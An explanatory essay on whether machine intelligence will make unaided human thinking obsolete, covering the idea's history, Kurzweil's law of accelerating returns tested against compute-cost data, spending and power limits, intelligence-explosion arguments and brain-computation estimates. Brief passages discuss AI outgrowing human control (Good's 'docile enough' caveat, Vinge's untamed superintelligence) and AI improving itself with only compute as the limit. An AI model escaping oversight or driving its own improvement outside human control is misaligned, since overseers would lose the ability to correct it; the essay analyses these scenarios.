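# Will unaided human thinking become obsolete as machine intelligence grows?

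## What would it mean for human thinking to become obsolete?

Human thinking would become obsolete if computers came to do mental work so much better than people that a person thinking alone had little or nothing left to contribute. Writers have predicted versions of this since 1863, when the machines they had in mind were steam engines and clocks, and computer scientists have put dates and numbers on the prediction since the 1970s.

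Writers use "obsolete" to mean different things. Scheutz (2025), in *Are AI Machines Making Humans Obsolete?*, worries about office jobs and about people surrendering control of their own devices. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, mean human extinction. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, argues that machines have only ever made jobs obsolete, never people. The cart put porters out of work, he notes, but there is no rush to build a machine that rides the Tour de France, because the public enjoys watching human riders exert themselves. The three works are mostly answering different questions, so they disagree less than they appear to.

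### Five claims in one word

"Obsolete" can mean that people get worse at thinking. The usual example is the decline of mental arithmetic after the calculator. As early as 1978, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that someone with a pocket calculator can divide two numbers without knowing long division. This meaning concerns people's absolute ability, compared with that of people before them. A society could lose its mental arithmetic and still, with calculators, get more sums right than ever.

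A different claim is that people fall behind machines. In August 1978, Moravec reports, a chess program from Northwestern University won one serious game and drew another against the chess master David Levy, who still won the match and a ten-year-old bet that no computer would beat him. Chess programs now beat every human player, and nobody had to get worse at chess for that to happen. People's relative capability fell, meaning what they can do compared with what machines can do at the same time.

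A person who falls behind machines can still be useful, just as a proofreader who writes far worse than a novelist can still catch the novelist's mistakes. To say that people add nothing to a result is a further claim. A clerk may be excellent at arithmetic, but re-adding by hand a column that a spreadsheet has already totalled either leaves the total the same or, if the clerk "corrects" it, makes it wrong. This further claim is about a person's marginal contribution, which is how much better or worse the result becomes when the person takes part, and which can be negative.

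Human thinking can also become obsolete in the sense that it no longer earns money. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person employed to do calculations by hand. Electronic machines eliminated the occupation. These people could calculate as well as before, but no one paid them for it because machines did it more cheaply. But people can still be paid for thinking that machines do better. Chess professionals make a living from games in which a phone could improve on their moves.

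Finally, people may no longer make the decisions. When a bank's fraud software blocks a card payment in a shop, usually no employee has looked at the transaction, and the customer disputes it afterwards. Who decides depends little on who is most capable. Patients decide on operations that their surgeons understand far better, and ministers overrule their experts. People can also hand a decision to a machine that is worse at it than they are, just because the machine is quick.

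El Louadi and Ben Romdhane mean extinction, which is separate from all of these senses. A species could die out while its thinking was still useful, or live comfortably long after its thinking had stopped being useful.

### What counts as unaided

Unaided human cognition is thinking done by people who have education, language and paper, but no AI, brain implant or genetic enhancement. The line is somewhat arbitrary, because schooling and writing are also inventions, and an adult with a notepad can do multiplications that almost nobody can do in their head. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as a gain over natural intelligence, a standard by which hardly anyone has thought unaided for centuries. He guessed that a PhD with a good computer workstation could get full marks on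 any written intelligence test then in existence.

There is still a decent reason to distinguish paper from AI. Paper stores what its user writes, but the user has to take every step of the reasoning, whereas an AI system takes steps itself, including some that its user could not have taken and may be unable to check. A pocket calculator is a borderline case because it carries out steps, but only those of a fixed procedure that the user chose.

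Another reason to exclude implants and genetic changes from the definition is that including them would let people escape obsolescence by a change of wording. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) thinks it is clear that "unenhanced humans" will reach a point where they cannot think fast enough to keep up with technology, and that people who merge with their machines will become vastly smarter. Whether he is predicting that human thought will triumph or be left behind depends on whether the merged people count as unaided.

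### Terms for size, speed and skill

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold gap is three orders of magnitude. A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude.

In 1978, Moravec wrote that the cost of computing had dropped by a factor of ten every five years since the 1950s. The amount of computing a fixed sum could buy therefore had a doubling time of 5 × log₁₀2 ≈ 1.5 years. He also judged a typical computer of the day to be a million times less powerful than a human brain. A million is six orders of magnitude, so at one order of magnitude every five years, the gap would close in thirty years.

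Engineers today usually measure computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part.

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, an ability it can use to answer questions, write prose or produce computer code. An AI agent is a model with access to tools and permission to carry out whole tasks. Scheutz's examples are managing a person's calendar and answering routine email. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with each other and sometimes with people. Because a benchmark normally tests the person and the machine separately, its scores help compare their abilities but don't show whether the two would do better together.

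### A short history of the idea

In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals and plants, that people were therefore creating their own successors, and that humanity would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humanity. Parts of the letter are plainly jokes, such as a passage on the courtship of steam engines, but its comparison of the two rates of progress has been the core of the argument for human obsolescence ever since.

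The mathematician Alan Turing applied the idea to digital computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), published after his death, he argued that machines able to store memories and learn from experience would come to surpass human intelligence.

The philosopher Günther Anders drew on the factory and the atomic bomb for an account of human obsolescence that doesn't require machines to think. His 1956 book is titled *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, and Pollman notes in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that "antiquatedness" is the more literal translation, though "obsolescence" is more natural English. The book opens with a visit to a technology museum in 1942, where Anders's companion hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to show such clumsy instruments among precise machines. According to Dawsey (2026) in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Anders argued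 that people's power to make things has grown rapidly while their powers to imagine, feel and take responsibility have not grown.

Anders also told a story about who makes decisions. In Fuchs's version, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, General Douglas MacArthur fed data into a computer to work out whether the United States should intervene in Korea. In Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, MacArthur instead loses the strategic decisions to an "electronic brain". The difference matters because a general remains in command when he consults a machine but not when it replaces him. The story is more useful as an illustration than as military history.

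In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that later writers rely on. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He held that human survival depends on building one early, and thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the year 2000.

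Moravec wrote in 1978 that machines would soon be slaving for people's "short term well being, and long term obsolescence". In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) extended this idea to culture, arguing that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next and no longer need human biology.

In 1993 Vinge gave the prediction its best-known deadline, expecting greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. Vinge said it would be surprising if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Until then, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that technological progress itself speeds up exponentially, so that by the end of the century machine intelligence would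 be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence.

Butler, Vinge and Kurzweil all expect machines to far surpass people, but they disagree about what happens next. Butler describes humans living like well-kept livestock, with machines still needing them because machines cannot yet breed or repair themselves without human help. Vinge thinks a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil expects machines to seem like "transcendent servants" to biological people, whose wishes the machines will satisfy with a trivial portion of their power. So people who agree completely about how capable machines will be relative to humans can still disagree about who will contribute and who will be in charge.

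### The argument in four premises

These writers differ in emphasis, but a common argument can be pieced together from them:

1. Machine computing keeps growing fast.
2. Computing turns into ability: machines with more of it can do more kinds of mental work, and do them better.
3. The human brain stays as it is.
4. A less able mind adds nothing to a more able one.

If computing keeps growing and more computing produces more ability, machine ability keeps rising. If the brain stays the same, human ability keeps falling relative to that of machines, even though no person has become less clever. These premises imply that people fall behind. The conclusion that people add nothing also requires the premise about less able minds.

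The early texts do not support all the premises equally. Moravec argued for the link between computing and ability by saying that computers could hardly match people at seeing or hearing until they processed as much data as the brain regions responsible. He also pointed out that evolution had produced intelligence separately in octopuses and in vertebrates, which suggested to him that intelligence takes no improbable leap once the hardware is there. He spoke too of the "limited and fixed intelligence of the brain", which is almost word for word the premise about humans.

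The premise about less able minds gets much less attention. Moravec's essay concludes that "we will simply be outclassed", but the clerk, the proofreader and the beaten chess player are all outclassed, and only the clerk is useless. Vinge comes closer to an argument when he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. His example gives a reason to doubt that speed alone can make up for a difference in kind, but it doesn't show that less able minds are useless to more able ones, since a dog can still help a shepherd.

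Even if all four premises are true, the argument supports only some of the five claims. It does not imply that people get worse at thinking, since it assumes an unchanged brain. Loss of earnings follows fairly directly where employers pay for results, but less directly where the public pays to watch a human perform, as with Scaruffi's cyclists. The conclusion that the more able party gets to decide would need another premise, about power or trust.

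Each premise can also fail while the others stand:

- Growth in computing could stall. Vinge described one way: designing the hardware becomes too complex to automate, and the performance curves level off.
- Computing could keep growing and buy less and less ability, at least at some kinds of work.
- The brain might not stay as it is. Moravec, having called its intelligence fixed, went on to imagine a surgeon replacing it with software, one clump of about a hundred neurons at a time.
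- A weaker mind might still notice what a stronger one misses.

The effect of some of these failures depends on when they happen. If computing stops growing, or its growth stops making machines more able, only after machines have passed people at most mental work, people will stay behind, though the gap will stop widening. But if the premise about less able minds is false, people can keep contributing however large the gap becomes.

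## Is there a law that makes technology accelerate?

The argument for obsolescence starts from the premise that machine computing will keep growing fast. Moravec and Vinge supported this premise mainly by citing past growth. Kurzweil offers an explanation for that growth, which gives a reason to expect it to continue. His law of accelerating returns holds that each advance in technology helps people make the next one, so progress is exponential or faster. He applies the law to everything from the first cells to the internet. In 2001 he estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, which would put about 20,000 years of progress, at the 2001 rate, into the twenty-first century. Nobody knows how to measure a year of progress, so this version of the law is nearly untestable. His version for computers includes equations and a fitted curve, which can now be checked against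 25 years of data.

### Kurzweil's equations

The model starts with two quantities. V is computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Putting the first equation into the second gives

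dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and therefore W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is an ordinary exponential, with a doubling time that never changes.

Kurzweil thought the data showed something faster. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. To get a shrinking doubling time out of the model, he added the resources that society spends on computation and let them grow exponentially as well. If spending grows at rate a, and k stands for all the constants multiplied together, then

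dW/dt = k e^(at) W.

Dividing by W and integrating gives ln(W/W₀) = (k/a)(e^(at) − 1), so

W = W₀ exp((k/a)(e^(at) − 1)).

This is a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

The 2001 essay gives a different solution. Its formula simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², so the growth rate rises linearly, and growth is much slower in the long run than a double exponential. Kurzweil's later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a true double exponential and omits only the "− 1", which changes only the starting value. These slips are minor. A bigger problem is that the acceleration comes entirely from spending, which Kurzweil assumes grows exponentially. If spending stays flat, growth is again an ordinary exponential.

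The model also assumes that twice the computing power produces exactly twice the rate of learning. Suppose instead that knowledge grows as V to some power p, so that dW/dt is proportional to W^p. The outcome then depends heavily on p:

| Power p | If spending is constant | If spending grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | W grows like t^(1/(1−p)), for example like t² when p = ½ | Ordinary exponential |
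| Exactly 1 | Ordinary exponential | Double exponential |
| Above 1 | W becomes infinite at a finite date | W becomes infinite sooner |

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* considers powers above one and rejects them because they imply infinite knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with finite matter and energy. It also shows that knowledge can follow a double exponential without growth in spending, if a network effect adds a term proportional to W ln W to its growth. The appendix does not discuss powers below one, though they require only the modest assumption that doubling the world's computers less than doubles the speed at which engineers learn.

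There is decent evidence that the true power is below one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If researchers count among the resources in Kurzweil's equation, that increase should have made the growth rate at least 18 times higher, with density doubling every six weeks or so. The extra researchers only maintained the old pace, which is roughly what the table gives for a power below one and growing spending. The paper also found research productivity falling sharply across a range of other industries, products and firms, which weakens a reply Kurzweil could make, that chipmaking was an ageing technology where good ideas are bound to be scarce.

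### Checking the curve

Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Kurzweil's curve gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second per $1,000 for the year 2000 and about 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the average AI chip delivered 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar at the end of 2025. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of binary digits in each, so this equals 1.75 × 10¹¹ eight-bit operations per second per dollar, or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. The curve's value for 2025 is about 300 times higher, and the curve had already passed the measured level in 2017.

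Some of the gap comes from the method of comparison. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2001, so $1,000 then is more like $1,900 now. The best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, delivers 2.6 times the average computing power per dollar, although this is based on what Google pays its manufacturers, and an outside buyer would pay more. With both adjustments, the shortfall is still about 60-fold. Other choices already favour Kurzweil, since the figures assume chips running at their theoretical peak and leave out the cost of the server around them. Kurzweil also said that his projections after 2000 assumed neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. AI chips do that kind of calculation, so the comparison already accounts for the lower cost.

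The growth rate is a better test than the level because it doesn't depend on what one counts as a calculation. Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and just under eleven months in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a fixed sum buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3). The series covers only twelve quarters and is very uneven. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Taken alone, the last eighteen months roughly fit Kurzweil's formula.

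Compared with longer records, that looks like a temporary speedup. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a doubling time of 3.7 years up to 2017, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, conclude that the cost of computation is still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. The newest figure of 1.7 years is close to the 1.5 years implied by Moravec's 1978 figures. At 1.7 years per doubling, a 300-fold shortfall takes about fourteen years to make up.

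Kurzweil's own recent figures also fall short of the curve. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gave a doubling time of about sixteen months and said that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. His old formula implies a gain of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. He now describes the long-term trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which is an ordinary exponential. The gain was still enormous, and a linear forecast would have been much less accurate than his.

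*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends the faster curve. It argues that measurements over a few years capture only one kind of hardware in its slowing phase, and that it is unwise to bet against a trend that has held since 1900. On that view, chips would become about 1,000 times cheaper per calculation between 2023 and 2030, compared with about 10 times under ordinary exponential growth. But the best chip in the essay's table performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per $1,000, about one-eightieth of what Kurzweil's formula predicts for 2023, a gap that is easy to miss on a chart covering a century. A former chip designer replied to the essay that successive hundredfold gains since 1997 had taken six, nine and eleven years, which means the doubling time lengthened from about 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7.

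There is good evidence of ordinary exponential growth in this century, but not of a double exponential. This weakens Kurzweil's law much more than it weakens the argument that unaided human thinking will become obsolete, which needs only fast growth. A doubling every 1.7 years multiplies computing per dollar by nearly 60 in a decade, while the brain stays as it is.

### Can the exponential last?

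Progress in every technology so far has eventually slowed, following an S-curve that is slow at first, then fast, then flat. Kurzweil agrees, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology flattens out, another replaces it. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. This history is accurate, but four transitions are a small sample, and a series of S-curves can add up to growth that speeds up, stays steady or slows down, depending on when each new technology arrives and how good it is. The recent shift to specialised AI chips fits his account of one technology replacing another, but it has not produced the acceleration.

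Physics eventually limits how efficient computing can become. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature, and a reader of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* estimates that reliable hardware would need more than 100 times that minimum. So far, this limit has left room for large gains. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about 10¹³ since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

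Another complaint is that Kurzweil chose examples that fit his law. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* says that he omits plenty of technologies that have broken it. Readers of the review gave examples including nuclear power, drug discovery, construction costs and transport, where the speed record for a crewed aircraft dates from 1976. Other readers defended him, saying that satellites had taken over the work of the fastest spy plane and that cars had become much safer without becoming faster. The defence works for some of the cases, but it relies on switching to a new measure whenever the original one stops improving, which makes the law impossible to disprove. As a claim about all technology, the law of accelerating returns looks false. However, the sceptics mostly accept that computing is an exception, and the case for obsolescence depends on computing.

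### Money and electricity

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the recent growth in AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in computing power. Kurzweil assumed this growth in spending in his model and did not explain it.

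Spending on AI can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If total AI investment grew at that pace, it would equal today's entire world output in about nine years. For now, the leading laboratories can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but they could lose that option within a few years. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their computing power every year after that would require world AI investment to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

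Electricity supply also limits this growth. The data centres that OpenAI rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Five more years of tripling would take one company to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build. Progress could continue even with flat investment, because companies would keep adding chips to those they already have, and the chips would keep improving. But growth would fall back towards the rate at which chips get cheaper, which is far below fivefold a year.

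### Has the economy started to accelerate?

Whether AI can fund its own growth is therefore important, and Nordhaus worked out how one might tell in advance. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour and materials. If it replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above one), computers take over a growing share of production and economic growth speeds up without limit. If it doesn't, labour and materials become the bottleneck, and further improvements in computing eventually make no difference to growth. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

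Nordhaus then ran six tests on US data. Productivity growth had slowed since 1970, capital per unit of output was not rising, and he found no hidden surge of productivity outside the computer industry. The evidence on elasticity was ambiguous. Two tests were weakly positive, because capital owners' share of income was growing and so was information technology's share of the capital stock. Extending those trends in a straight line, he estimated that the take-off, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, was a century or more away.

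The straight line is the weak point, because a test for acceleration shouldn't assume that the trend won't accelerate. A reader commenting on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the data cover a short period and that the model relies on strong assumptions about how technology works. The tests are more useful when repeated, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats them monthly with twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing old upward trends. Output and productivity growth showed no break, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

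Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), infers that AI is making a large contribution because output in information and communication industries has risen while employment there has fallen. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus staff after a disruption, with no new technology involved. National statistics can't yet settle this, and they would be among the last places for an acceleration to appear. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines. Growth figures recorded while people still do much of that work reveal little about what would follow.

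### Machines that improve machines

In Kurzweil's model, computers help human engineers learn faster, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion, machines replace the engineers. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made Good's idea into a more careful argument. He argued that there will be AI of human level, which will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is far more intelligent still. Each step holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, complained after hearing Chalmers speak that he never defined his terms. The exception for defeaters also covers nearly everything that sceptics worry about, including money, electricity and harder problems.

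The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine 10% better than its designers can build a successor 10% better than itself, and each successor does the same. After fifty generations, the newest machine is more than 100 times as capable as the first. If each improvement is instead half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines never get more than about 21% better than the starting point, even if the improvements continue forever. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of his 27 commentators concentrated on it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky frames the same question in economic terms, as one about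 the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the returns are high enough. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument explains that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This evidence is suggestive, but whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating points is exponential growth in odds.

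In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued more broadly that no individual brain designs an intelligence greater than itself, because invention is the work of a whole civilisation with its accumulated tools and knowledge. He pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, yet its progress has been roughly linear despite exponentially growing effort, because new bottlenecks keep appearing. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in chips. This is a good reason to expect that faster research alone won't cause an explosion, but a weaker reason to think that nothing could, because a limited supply of human researchers has had to clear every bottleneck so far, and AI could multiply that supply.

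By 2026 the AI company Anthropic had some internal measurements of this. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its model Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An earlier internal experiment, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, compared Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research with a human researcher's. Claude's choices held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

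The effect on speed is smaller so far. According to Benzinga, the company also says in the risk report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe AI has doubled its speed. Even if writing code took up half of a research project and Claude did all of it instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast, because everything else would take as long as before.

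These figures show that the feedback loop exists and suggest that it is getting stronger, but they don't show whether it is strong enough to cause runaway growth. That depends on whether a model twice as capable improves AI more than twice as fast, which would mean that Kurzweil's power p is above one. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating p continuously and accepting a claim of runaway growth only if p stays above one while limits on electrical power, memory and heat are not constraining growth. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, as The Decoder reports it, AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. Those systems would still have to wait for chips, power stations and investors, although they could write better software for the chips they already had.

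## How much computing does a human brain do, and have machines matched it?

Brains don't do floating point arithmetic, so researchers have to convert what a brain does into an equivalent number of operations per second. Their estimates run from about 10¹² to 10²¹. Despite that range, many writers now start from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On that figure, a single Nvidia H100 chip already does as many operations per second as a brain, but the world's people together still do about 400 times as many as the world's AI chips.

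### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and programmers had already written robot vision software that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the arithmetic. The retina sends its output along about a million nerve fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

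10⁶ detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last step is the least certain, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls getting 10¹² in the 1970s by counting switching operations, then 10¹³ in the 1980s by scaling up the retina by number of neurons. He got 10¹⁴ when he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

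Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. The special chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would be consistent with the estimate. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency, and a brain ten times as powerful, used with an efficiency of one three-hundredth, would have fitted the match equally well.

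### Counting connections

Kurzweil ignored particular parts of the brain and multiplied three round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005) rounds this to 10¹⁶. Before rounding, the figure is 200 times Moravec's, and the whole difference could come from the assumption that every connection calculates 200 times a second without a break. Real neurons are silent most of the time. If the average neuron fires once a second, and each signal arriving at a connection counts as one calculation, the same 10¹⁴ connections perform 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Kurzweil's number is therefore closer to the brain's maximum capacity than to its actual activity.

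### How much would be enough

The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can, given the right software. He tries four methods and puts most weight on the "mechanistic method", which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's signals in just enough detail to reproduce its abilities.

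Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes, which cross from one cell to the next at connections called synapses. The calculation has two main parts:

- **Passing signals on.** The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the average neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach a synapse every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP for each one, this takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
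- **Deciding whether to fire.** About 10¹¹ neurons, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, also take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The sum stays within roughly the same range. Carlsmith expects the computing needed for learning to fall within that range too, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, though he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. He thinks the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, may matter a great deal to how people think and still add little to the total, because they are mostly slower, less precisely targeted or less common than spikes.

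His functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up the computing required to the whole brain, as Moravec did. Its estimates range from 10¹¹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Besides finding edges, the retina can anticipate motion and adjust to changes in lighting, for instance. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Image classifiers give a much lower estimate. A network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match a person's rate of ten images a second. If that were all the visual cortex did, and the visual cortex held 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. The visual cortex does much more than that, but nobody knows how much more.

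The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computing. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and at room temperature the minimum energy for erasing a bit allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP needs at least one erasure, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The communication method works from how much information moves around the brain, and he mentions it mainly in the hope that someone else will pursue it.

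Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a human brain does, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

The high end of Carlsmith's range comes largely from detailed models of single neurons. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated neuron, including the way its branches combine incoming signals. Running a network like that for every neuron in the brain would take around 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁰ per neuron, which is 10,000 times the highest estimate from his mechanistic method. This is decent evidence that neurons are complicated, but much weaker evidence that a machine needs 10²¹ FLOP/s to think as well as a person, because a general-purpose network may be a very inefficient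 way to imitate a neuron, and much of what one neuron does may not affect how well the brain thinks.

### Why "equivalent to a brain" has no single meaning

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith uses the example of a bridge to explain a problem his question avoids. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river, but the only bridge they know is made of steel. By studying what the steel does, they might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but they would not learn the minimum, since a cleverer design might need far fewer. The number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge also depends on what they want to match, such as its strength or its weight.

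Moravec asked how big a computer has to be to imitate a person, but he also considered the reverse and judged that a person imitating a computer manages less than one instruction a second. By that measure, all 8.2 billion people working together amount to less than a hundred-thousandth of one H100. Both comparisons are fair, but the one relevant to obsolescence is how much hardware a machine needs to do people's mental work, which is close to what Carlsmith estimated.

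### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates mostly rework the same inputs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also starts from 10¹⁵ but raises it because the brain is so efficient, to 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ a second, with a margin of a hundredfold either way. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says that the question has "no canonical answer".

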